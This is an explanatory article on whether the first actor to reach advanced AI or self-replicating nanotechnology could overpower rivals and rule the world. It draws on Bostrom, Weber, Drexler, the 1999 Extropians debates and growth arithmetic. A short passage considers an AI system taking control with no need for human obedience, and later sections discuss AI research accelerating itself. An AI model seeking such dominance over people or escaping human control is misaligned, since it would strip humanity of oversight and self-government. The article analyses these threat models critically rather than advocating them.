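# Decisive physical capability and authority over society after a technological lead

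## The claim that the first to a new technology could rule the world

A technological lead is the time between one actor gaining a capability and its nearest rival gaining it. Most leads bring modest rewards, such as a few years of high profits for a firm or a better rifle for an army. Some writers on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the molecular scale) expect some future lead to bring much more. They think the first state, company, group or AI system to cross a certain threshold of capability could overpower everyone else and then govern the world.

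The idea is older than today's AI. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler forecast that machines able to copy themselves could give one state a military force almost overnight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named AI and molecular nanotechnology as fields in which a breakthrough might put a single agency decisively ahead, and said the agency could then use its lead to stop others from catching up. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, remarked that hardly anyone believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, treated much the same belief as one of the main positions among experts and called it the dominance doctrine.

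### The four claims inside it

In its strongest form, the claim is that AI systems will at some point be able to do most AI research themselves. Progress would then depend on how good the best systems are, so the leader would advance faster than everyone else, and even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would use its systems to develop drone swarms, missile defences good enough to weaken a nuclear counterattack, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and factories that produce all of this faster than anyone else can. It could then neutralise every opponent easily and at little risk, shut down competing AI programmes by threat or attack, and keep the resulting order in place permanently. The argument for nanotechnology is the same, except that self-copying factories take the place of self-improving software.

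This account joins four claims that can each be true or false without the next one:

1. A lead yields superior weapons. This is a matter of engineering and industry. A discovery is some way from thousands of working machines, and the machines have to exist before rivals make the same discovery.
2. The weapons can disarm every rival. "Every" is a demanding word here, since nuclear deterrence works on the principle that a few surviving warheads can make an attack a bad bargain.
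3. The disarmed obey. People without an army can still refuse to work, hide what they own, or lie to whoever gives the orders.
4. Obedience becomes authority. Those who gave in to a threat come to accept that the leader has a right to command them. If they never do, the leader has to keep the threat going.

It helps to consider the claims separately, because someone who knows a lot about chip factories may know nothing about why conquered provinces pay their taxes. The overall claim also requires all four to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a four-in-five chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so a person can think each claim likely and the overall claim more likely false than true.

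However, a leader may not need the whole chain. One that wants only to stop rival AI programmes needs to have the weapons, disarm its rivals, and get them to obey a single order, "do not build this". An AI system with no use for people would not need anyone to obey it. This possibility worries people who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine. They largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will advance and how strong it will become, but they doubt that any human will control it.

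### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Bostrom calls what the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. Grace gives the definition from his 2014 book as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The advantage is relative to its time and place. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now. It also warns that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. For example, a state that could burn every city on earth, but would lose all its own cities in retaliation, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

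Grace points out that the world's AI programs could together far outperform humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would be running them for different purposes. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. Electric motors, for example, do far more work than all human muscles combined, but they have not enabled anyone to rule the world.

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage includes domination, so anyone who grants that an actor has one has already granted that it could disarm its rivals and make them obey. *Decisive physical capability* covers only the military part. It means the ability to defeat or disarm all rivals by force with losses the leader would accept, and it leaves open whether anyone would then obey.

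Bostrom's second term, "singleton", describes the world after such a victory, though a singleton could also arise in other ways. It is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to Bostrom, its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would therefore not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

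A singleton could be a government, such as a world republic or a world dictatorship, but it could also be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that the inhabitants almost never noticed. Bostrom also counts a moral code if it spreads everywhere, directs behaviour closely enough, and gives each person an incentive to follow it and to favour others who do. All these arrangements can solve coordination problems for the whole world, such as arms races. In his 2014 book, Bostrom made this ability the defining feature of a singleton.

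An actor might hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it, without forming a singleton. A singleton might also form without any leader, if cultures slowly converge on the same values or states tire of arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually arise, partly because of the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Even if that trend continues, it lends little support to the idea that the first actor to build some machine will end up in charge.

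He also acknowledged the danger that a bad singleton might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example, but none of these remedies would be available against a singleton.

### A robber, an occupying army and a tax office

Taxation, which Bostrom listed among the powers of a singleton, helps show what obedience and authority involve. A robber takes a man's wallet, an occupying army demands a monthly sum from a town, and a tax office sends out forms. All three obtain money, and all three are ultimately backed by force.

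The robber gets what the man is carrying, but only once, and then has to get away. The army gets its money every month, but it depends on the mayor and his clerks to tell it who owns what, and the payments stop when the garrison leaves. The tax office collects from millions of people who have never met an armed tax collector. It knows roughly what they earn because their employers report it, and it keeps collecting when the government changes.

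Compliance means doing what someone orders for any reason, including fear. The man in the alley and the town both comply. Authority is a position whose orders people obey because they accept the holder's right to give them. The tax office has much authority, but some taxpayers pay only because they fear the fine.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) made a related distinction between power and domination. He defined power as the probability that an actor within a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. Domination (*Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control") is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his example, which falls somewhere between the robber and the army, a Bedouin chief levies contributions from the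 caravans that pass his stronghold. The travelers change and share nothing but their route, yet the chief dominates them all, for which he needs a band of followers.

Power can fall short of domination. A bank with a monopoly can dictate terms to other banks, but Weber declined to call this authority. It would become authority only if the bank could expect the others to obey its orders because they were orders, whatever they contained. A company that sold its AI to the whole world might be in a similar position. It could have enormous influence over prices and terms without being able to order anyone to do anything.

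Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, reads Weber as holding that domination, unlike power, depends on the consent of its subjects. Weber's own wording is looser. He required "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", but allowed that it might come from self-interest and accepted that people sometimes submit out of helplessness. Anter also stresses that the probability of obedience is a matter of degree. For a world ruler, this raises the questions of how many people would obey, how promptly, and which orders.

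Rule lasts longer when people believe in it than when it rests only on fear and self-interest. Weber thought that custom, personal advantage, affection and ideals, even taken together, are not a reliable basis for rule, and that rulers under every system of authority therefore try to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. By legitimacy he meant the belief that a ruler is entitled to rule, but philosophers also use the word for actually being entitled. An impostor whom the whole country takes for the rightful heir is legitimate only in Weber's sense. Weber's sense is the one that bears on whether a conqueror's rule would last.

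He sorted the belief by its grounds:

- Legal authority rests on a belief in rules and in the right of those who hold office under them to give orders. People pay the tax inspector because of the post, and would pay her successor.
- Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long-standing custom, as when villagers give a hereditary chief his usual share of the harvest.
- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet whose disciples live on gifts. It tends to disappear when success does. In China, Weber wrote, a flood or a drought could force the emperor to do public penance or even to abdicate.

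A leader that had just disarmed the world would have little legal or traditional authority abroad. Its best source of authority might be the prestige of victory, which resembles charisma and fades in the same way. But Weber also described rulers who can drop the pretence of legitimacy because their subjects are helpless and their guards share their interests. Such a ruler still has to give the guards some reason to obey. On Weber's account, then, it is possible to rule a population without having authority over it, and such authority matters more for how long rule lasts and how hard it is to maintain than for whether it can begin.

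The political theorist Hannah Arendt used the word "power" differently from Weber. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) disputed Mao's slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun, which she saw gaining ground on the New Left. She held that violence uses tools to multiply a person's strength. Power arises when people act together and, in a line that Anter quotes, vanishes the moment they disperse. A gun can therefore produce "the most instant and perfect obedience" but never power, she writes in a passage collected in *In Arendt's own words* (2008). By her definition, the robber whom Weber would call powerful has only violence.

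Arendt thought that violence could sometimes win. Richard Bernstein's *Violence* quotes her judgement that Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre and submission if it had met Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England. So she could accept that disarmed people might obey, while denying that their obedience would ever become power merely because the threat of force continued. She allowed that robot soldiers might change the balance between violence and power.

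In 1984, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. The general of an occupying army can have anyone in town shot without asking permission, provided his soldiers can find the person, but he does not know what the baker earned last year. The tax office knows, but it cannot shoot anyone or change the tax rate on its own. Overwhelming weapons would give a leader a great deal of despotic power, but the knowledge and offices needed to run a tax system would have to come from officials already in place or from a newly built system.

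### Who holds the claim about AI, and who doubts it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for AI most bluntly in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, arguing that a lead of months could be decisive and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Amadori and colleagues also cite Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote more cautiously that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Not all of these claims are forecasts of world rule. Aschenbrenner, for example, imagines the winner offering not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology. The doubters include a broad camp that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement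 doctrine, which expects AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others. Grace's notes record older doubts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In the same notes, the economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, said he had never seen one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

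## How self-replicating manufacture could turn a lead into arms

The first of the four claims is that a lead yields superior weapons. Ordinary industry turns a lead into weapons slowly. A country that invents a better tank still has to convert its factories, train workers and wait for parts, which gives its rivals years to copy the tank or counter it. The idea that a lead of weeks might be enough depends on a factory that could make another factory as easily as it made anything else.

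Molecular manufacturing is the best-known proposal for self-replicating manufacture. It would build large products with machines that place molecules under programmed control, but nobody has built such a machine. Drexler, who made the 1980s forecast about self-copying machines, has spent much of his career describing how molecular manufacturing might work.

### From feedstock to a second factory

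Drexler set out his most careful design in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, summarise it as a desktop system weighing about a kilogram, which would work in these steps:

1. Small organic molecules flow in as feedstock. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* suggests natural gas, propane or acetylene, with traces of a few other simple molecules. The machine also needs electricity and cooling.
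2. A sorting mechanism picks out the molecules it needs and turns each one to face the right way.
3. Mills, which repeat one fixed operation on a stream of parts, press reactive molecules against a workpiece so that a chemical bond forms at a chosen spot. This is mechanosynthesis. It produces blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across.
4. Programmable arms join the blocks into larger parts, and larger arms join those parts in turn. The whole system has ten stages, and each stage is bigger and slower than the one before.
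5. If the factory can make every part that it contains, it can make another factory.

Ten stages of assembly are enough to get from molecules to a car because each stage multiplies the size of the parts. In Drexler's example, robots assemble the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assemble each of those from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down to molecules.

Step three is the radical one, because Drexler's arms would control which molecules meet. A chemist can choose the ingredients and the temperature, but the molecules in the flask still meet at random. Drexler expected that small errors would not add up as they do in metalworking, because a chemical bond either forms or does not. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, which could push a molecule into the wrong place, so he designed the arms to be short and thick. He thought they could keep errors down to one in a trillion.

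The scheme depends on copying because it needs so many machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A mechanical arm that placed a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to place them all, and finishing in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms. If a thousand arms fit in a cubic micron, all of them would fit in a tablespoon, but no workshop could make them one by one. Small machines would have to make more small machines, over and over, before the first full-sized factory existed.

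Drexler has given several estimates of how long self-replication would take. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, he imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes. He later dropped the floating replicator as needlessly complicated and turned to the factory. The *Nanosystems* design makes about a kilogram of product in about an hour, so a one-kilogram factory could copy itself in about an hour. The book's list of capabilities allows a little more time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the technology as a possible global risk, quotes the list as including production systems that double the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours).

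In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler estimated how quickly a factory could make the parts for another like it. A conveyor that moves at ten centimetres a second, with parts one nanometre apart, delivers 100 million parts a second. He cut this rate by a factor of 100 to allow for the factory's other tasks, and calculated that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, "given adequate energy inputs and cooling". These calculations are based on designs and leave out breakdowns, repairs and the time needed to diagnose faults in the first copy.

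### Drexler's argument for a sudden military force

Drexler (2006) connects self-replicating manufacture to weapons in "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book. He argues that assemblers, his word for machines that place molecules, would have three properties that matter to an army. They could multiply until they were abundant within days. They could make almost anything, including copies of existing weapons in better materials. And because they would work with atoms, whose behaviour physicists already understand, engineers could design their products years before the first assembler existed.

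He calls this last practice design-ahead, and his argument depends on it. In a normal arms programme, engineers design a weapon after a discovery and then build it. With design-ahead, the plans would be finished before the machine existed, leaving only manufacture, which replication makes fast. A state that made the breakthrough could then create "a decisive military force", if not overnight, "then at least with unprecedented speed". AI that automated engineering would help with both the designs and the assemblers.

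Drexler also wrote that while a bomb can only blast things, nanomachines and AI could infiltrate and govern a territory or even the world. Fast factories alone do not establish that whoever had them could rule people and make them obey.

He advised that whoever came first, whom he called the "leading force", should hand out limited assemblers that could make houses and computers but not weapons, along with sealed laboratories where anyone could experiment safely, so that other groups had less reason to build their own assemblers. It might also destroy the records of how it had made its first crude machines. He thought these measures would only delay independent development. Only detailed policing of the whole world, "on a totalitarian scale", could stop it permanently, and he judged such policing roughly as dangerous as the development it would prevent.

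Design-ahead may not give the leader an advantage, because rivals can do it too. If the behaviour of atoms is public knowledge, a country that builds its first assembler a month after the leader may still be a year ahead in designing what to make with it.

### What a week's lead is worth

Suppose that the leader and its rival each begin with one factory of the same size, and that every factory takes the same time, T, to double the stock. The leader begins earlier by the length of its lead, L. After a time t the leader has 2^(t/T) factories and the rival has 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

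advantage = 2^(L/T)

The ratio does not depend on the time t, so it stays the same for as long as both sides keep doubling. The length of the lead matters only relative to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a one-year lead | Time to grow from 1 kilogram to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 128 times | larger than any physical limit allows | about 30 days |
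| 30 days | 1.18 times | about 4,600 times | about 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.01 times | 2 times | about 30 years |

The last column follows because a million tonnes is a billion kilograms, and 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Growth from a desktop machine to a large national industry therefore takes about 30 doublings, whatever the doubling time.

At the doubling time of 10,000 seconds given in *Nanosystems*, one kilogram of factory would double 60 times in a week and reach about a fifth of the mass of the atmosphere, so something would have to stop the growth well before then. Energy supply is a likely limit. Suppose that each kilogram of new factory takes ten kilowatt-hours to make. A leader doubling half a million tonnes of factories in one hour would then need five terawatts, more than the average output of all the world's power stations. The factories could make their own solar panels,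 but Drexler estimates that several terawatts of solar power would need a square of panels roughly 200 kilometres on a side. Nearly all of that energy would also end up as heat, which the owner would have to remove. Spread over a day, the same doubling needs about 0.2 terawatts, so a large stock of factories would probably double more slowly than a small one.

When the leader reaches such a ceiling, its stock stops growing while the rival's keeps growing. If both have the same ceiling, the rival catches up after a time equal to the original lead.

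The military value of a manufacturing lead depends partly on how long weapons take to design, test and deploy. Suppose each side starts with one kilogram of factory, which doubles daily and stops growing after 30 doublings, and the leader starts a week before its rival. The leader reaches the ceiling on day 30 and the rival on day 37. If the leader finishes its weapon designs on day 20, it can start building weapons with about 1,000 tonnes of factory, when the rival has only eight. If the designs take until day 40, the two sides have equal numbers of factories, and the leader no longer has an advantage in production. It may still be a week ahead in weapons, but only if the rival's designers also started a week late.

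Faster copying makes this worse for the leader. With a doubling time of one hour, the leader fills up after 30 hours and the rival a week later, so the leader must have its designs ready within about eight days of its first factory. Some of the delay is also hard to shorten by adding machines. Engineers can test a thousand prototypes at once, but if a fault takes three months to appear, they still have to wait three months to see it.

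The formula assumes that both sides double at the same speed. If the leader uses its first products to improve its factories, its doubling time falls while the rival's does not, and the ratio between them grows instead of staying fixed. The strongest claims about short leads rely on the leader speeding up in this way.

### Weeks of lead, debated in 1999

In a January 1999 debate on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Billy Brown argued that if engineers automated design well before anyone built an assembler, the first group to put nanotechnology to military use would instantly become the world's dominant military power. He thought this group would probably have a few weeks' lead, which would leave the second group hopelessly outmatched. Sandberg (1999) asked him what assumptions he was making.

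Brown (1999) replied the same day that there would be a large library of finished designs, and that the new fabricators could make conventional military hardware without expensive redesign. Battlefield robots would be easier to program than assemblers, so the leader would not run short of soldiers. Brown therefore expected the leader to spend the first few days making fabricators, then divide its output between supercomputers and arms. The arms would guard the borders while the computers ran engineering AIs that improved everything else. At Drexler's construction rates, the leader would outweigh all existing conventional forces within weeks, and anyone who built an assembler later would follow the same growth curve but well behind.

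Brown added that he did not think this was the most likely case, since automated engineering was progressing slowly. In a later message, which Sandberg quotes, he reduced the scenario to four conditions: automated engineering is very easy, nanotechnology design is manageable, computers are very fast, and nanotechnology is for some reason very hard to build. He had come to think that these conditions contradict one another. He reasoned that computers fast enough to design the most advanced devices would have to be built with simpler nanotechnology, and by then nanotechnology would no longer be very hard to build.

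In his reply of 9 January, Sandberg accepted the conditions for the sake of argument and asked who would be running the project. He argued that investors in such expensive research would want a return, so most of the new machines would be used to make money. He asked whether the board of 3M would decide to take over the world "in a literal and very military sense". Someone on the project who disliked the plan could also leak the assembler, and a second group would soon succeed anyway, helped by knowing that it could be done. If progress after the breakthrough quickly reached the physical limits, the first group's advantage would disappear unless it had meanwhile gained another, such as an entrenched market position or a monopoly.

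That last point is the same as the ceiling in the arithmetic. The others apply less to a government, because a defence ministry does not need a return on its investment and may start with a military purpose. Still, governments leak too, and it is hard to hide that something is possible once it has been done.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for his warnings about AI, thought Brown had the outcomes reversed. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that primitive nanotechnology would lead to unstable competition and wars with "half-baked weapons", while someone who got mature nanotechnology all at once could take over the world without much trouble. He expected nanotechnology to start out primitive. He also expected the idealists at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, to publish their breakthroughs, after which someone else would try to monopolise them. Sandberg replied that it is quite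 hard to monopolise something many people may already have downloaded.

### Replication by degrees

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, during an online debate with Robin Hanson. He began by imagining a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, one of which succeeds a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread over the Earth in two days, so a week's lead would seem to be plenty.

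He then gave reasons to doubt it. Replicators are not enough to take over the world, because their owner also needs weapons, surveillance or some other means to govern, all of which take a lot of engineering. A group that has replicators of its own would not automatically have tested weapon designs. He thought *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumes that a failed part fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Programmers already have complete control over every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make software work.

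Self-replication also comes by degrees. A factory might make 25 per cent of its own parts, then 90 per cent, then 99 per cent, and still need a computer chip from outside. Even a small missing part can limit growth. Suppose a factory makes 99 per cent of its own mass and its owner buys the remaining one per cent from suppliers who can deliver a tonne a day. The owner can then add at most 100 tonnes of factory a day, so growth becomes steady instead of doubling. On Yudkowsky's account, no country would suddenly become the sole owner of self-replication. When one had machines that copied themselves from raw materials in the environment, others would have machines that did it from prepared feedstock, and others would be building theirs on assembly lines. They would all still have nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

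This did not wholly reassure him. Today, a laboratory that develops a 50 per cent better battery has little immediate effect on the world, because somebody still has to build the battery plant. If factories could rebuild themselves and their products within minutes, he wrote, a defence minister might learn of the same improvement and have five minutes before every enemy weapon contained it. In general, the more of its own supply chain a technology can replace, the less its owner depends on trading partners and the more one improvement contributes to the next. A nanofactory sent back to 1950 with a library of designs might let its owner conquer the world, whereas a modern computer would not, because it could not make more computers.

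Hanson has since accepted part of Drexler's economic argument for this. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says Drexler is probably right that such manufacturing would shorten supply chains, lower the fixed cost of factories, and make production and retooling far faster than they are today.

In Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories*, J. Storrs Hall disputed the futurist Michael Anissimov's prediction that the first good nanofactory would lead to near-exponential growth in their number. Hall expected early nanofactories to be unreliable, expensive, limited in the inputs they could use and able to make very few products, mostly from the same materials they were made of. Each new device would take skilled scientists thousands of steps to make, and a factory would probably break down before it could copy itself. Hall compared owning one to owning the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers,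 in 1946. Even owning an advanced nanofactory, he thought, would be like receiving a modern supercomputer in 1946 with no software and having to program it with switches.

The comparison with the ENIAC is a stronger argument against a sudden takeover by whoever builds the first machine than against one several generations of machines later, when nanofactories work well and one country has better ones than the rest. Hall thought that the governments of the major powers, which already have nuclear weapons, would probably be furthest along by then and would have little reason to disturb the status quo. He also expected fairly capable AI to exist before working nanofactories, and to make their software and product designs quicker and cheaper to develop. If AI shortens the equivalent of the decades between the ENIAC and the modern computer to a year or two, the world would have much less time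 before such a takeover became possible than Hall's comparison suggests.

### A race between equals

If early machines are crude and several countries are developing them, the likely result is a contest between roughly equal states. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft conference paper from the late 1990s, Gubrud thought the danger lay in such a contest.

Gubrud assumed mature replicators that copy themselves in perhaps 15 minutes. Given the right facilities, they could multiply within hours until resources ran out, and the build-up of finished weapons might take as little as a day. A country that started one generation late would have roughly half its opponent's forces. One that started an hour late would be four generations behind and outnumbered 16 to one. Even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so neither side could safely wait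 to see what the other was doing. Gubrud contrasted this with the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, when an extra thousand missiles on either side changed very little.

The danger would continue after both sides ran out of materials. Their forces would be in contact throughout the oceans and in orbit, which belong to nobody, and a side that struck everywhere at once would have an advantage over one that had to react. Each side would also want to claim more territory and raw materials before the other did. A leader that used its week to seize disputed resources could raise its own ceiling in the arithmetic above and lower its rival's.

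Gubrud found it very plausible that a country with a sufficient lead could disarm all the others, perhaps with few casualties, but he did not find it plausible that any country would get such a lead. The cost of a crash programme rises steeply the sooner it has to succeed, so a rich country might gain a few years at most, and poorer ones would not be far behind. Many governments would join in once the technology seemed to be about five years' work away. Existing nuclear arsenals would continue to deter attack until the new machines were very refined. He thought that people who imagine future weapons often mistakenly assume that only their own side will have them.

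However, fear of a technological lead can cause a war even if no country gains one. Gubrud thought the most compelling reason to expect an arms race was that every country would fear another's lead and want to prevent it. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix also list a fast arms race that leads to global war among the dangers of molecular manufacturing.

### Whether anyone could build it

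The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued that a machine could not control a reaction atom by atom, because the "fingers" needed to hold all the atoms would not fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He has since complained that Smalley was attacking a universal machine able to build any possible object, which he says he never claimed either. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled the question.

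Drexler wants to start with soft machines made from proteins and DNA, which work in water, and use them to build progressively harder ones, ending with a dry factory that makes things from materials like diamond. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from the soft machines to the hard ones. He attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science, whereas Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and how to pursue it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials, which may be close to what *Nanosystems* proposes.

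The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American nanotechnology programme requested by Congress, considered whether systems could feasibly build complex products with molecular precision. According to Open Philanthropy, the report named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. It recommended experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgement after 20 years of confusion. However, the report gives very little support to a doubling time of an hour, because that figure depends on speed and error rates. Open Philanthropy's own inquiry found no scientific consensus on feasibility, and no generally accepted proof or refutation.

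Researchers have since carried out some of the experiments. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine tip over a surface and can push single atoms about. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes an inverted version, in which the surface carries a thin scattering of tall molecules that serve as tools and the tip is the object being built. The operator lines up one molecule with a chosen hydrogen atom on the tip and brings the two together until they react and the hydrogen comes away. Blue, Ahmed and colleagues report adding and removing single silicon atoms and pairs of carbon atoms in *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported making carbon structures on silicon this way in *Atomically precise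 mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, a preprint that Freitas co-authored.

These results count against the strongest form of Smalley's objection, that controlled placement could not work at all. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary on them, notes that Drexler never denied that a factory would also need many different reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. None of that exists yet. Blue and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin (about −269°C) with specially made tool molecules. Nearly everything the military argument needs, including the copying, still has to be developed to get from placing atoms one at a time in a cold laboratory to running 14 quadrillion arms at a million operations a second.

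Progress on the soft route has been faster, and AI has contributed a lot to it. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes this route as starting with the molecular machines in living cells, such as the ribosome, and making them more machinelike. AI programs can now predict how a protein will fold and design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized work on protein design and structure prediction. By late 2026, no published work had turned such proteins into a programmable machine that builds hard materials, let alone one that also builds copies of itself. AI has therefore helped mostly with protein design, and it is unknown whether it will help close the gap that Jones pointed to.

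Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Sandberg mentioned in 1999 that several lines of reasoning pointed to a transition to nanotechnology around 2020. In 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build one in that time, and nobody has. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a sudden dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government had run a secret project. If they are right, rivals would have years of warning, and the race Gubrud described would begin long before anyone had a lead to exploit.

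### Robots that build robots

The formula applies to any machines that make more of themselves, so a leader might get some of the same effect from ordinary robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could double its stock of robots and factories if AI supplied all the skill and planning. Forethought called the work a rough note.

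One of Forethought's two methods for estimating the doubling time compares the value of American factories and machines with what manufacturing adds in a year. The capital is worth about twice the annual output, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought cut this to a year or less, reasoning that the factories could run day and night under better management. The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A simple calculation gives five months, but robots that multiplied that fast would need new factories within weeks, and allowing for this raises the estimate to about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

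If industrial capacity doubles once a year, a one-month lead gives the leader about six per cent more capacity than a rival that started at the same size. Starting size matters more, because a rival that begins with twice as much industry cancels a full year of the leader's head start. A small country or a single company could therefore be well ahead in AI and still lose the race to build arms.

Forethought expects the doubling time to fall below a year. Judging from how costs have fallen in other industries, it thinks the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. The leader would make those improvements first, and its advantage would widen for as long as it could keep them to itself. Forethought uses animals to estimate an upper limit on the speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so it suggests that machines complex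 enough to rebuild an economy might eventually double in days or weeks, perhaps through nanotechnology. At those speeds, a lead of a few months would be enormous. A country that began with a one-year doubling time would need several doublings, and probably several years, to get there, and its lead in AI would have to last that long.

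## How long a lead in AI would last, and whether it would grow

The leads that researchers can measure in AI today last months, while building up a robot industry would probably take years. A leader would need its lead to last much longer than that, or to become more valuable as time went on. It helps to separate three quantities:

- The lead in time is the number of months before the rival can do what the leader can do now.
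- The gap in capability is how much better the leader's systems are than the rival's on the same day.
- Fielding time is how long a side takes to turn a capability into working equipment, with crews, spare parts and tested software.

A lead in AI may not produce a lead in equipment if the leader takes longer than its rival to field it. The leader's head start in equipment equals its lead in AI, plus the rival's fielding time, minus its own. Suppose the leader is four months ahead in AI but needs 24 months to field a new kind of drone, while the rival needs 18. The rival would have the drones two months before the leader.

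### When a lead grows

Suppose the leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the rival with 1.0. If each side's capability, x, grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its size (dx/dt = x), the leader stays 10 per cent ahead, just as the ratio between two stocks of factories stays fixed if both take the same time to double.

Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate itself rises as x rises. A simple case is dx/dt = x², where doubling x makes growth four times as fast. The solution, with x₀ as the starting value, is:

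x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

The table takes one unit of time to be 11 months, which keeps the numbers round.

| t | Months elapsed | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The leader's curve goes to infinity after ten months and the rival's after eleven. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding at some point, but a small lead can become enormous before then.

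The lead in time, however, stays at one month. Both sides are on the same curve, so the rival reaches 1.1 after one month and every later level exactly one month after the leader. Super-exponential growth makes that month a larger advantage but does not lengthen the lead. If some level of x is enough to defeat the rival, the leader has one month when only it has reached that level.

The lead in time lengthens only if the two sides stop following the same growth curve, for example because the leader buys most of the world's chips, and it shortens if the rival can copy the leader's advances.

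### AI research that speeds itself up

Growth of this kind could happen in AI research if AI systems did the research that improved them. Take a company with a fixed stock of chips, whose AI does all its research. When the AI becomes twice as good at research, the work goes twice as fast. But doubling the AI's ability again will probably take more work, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

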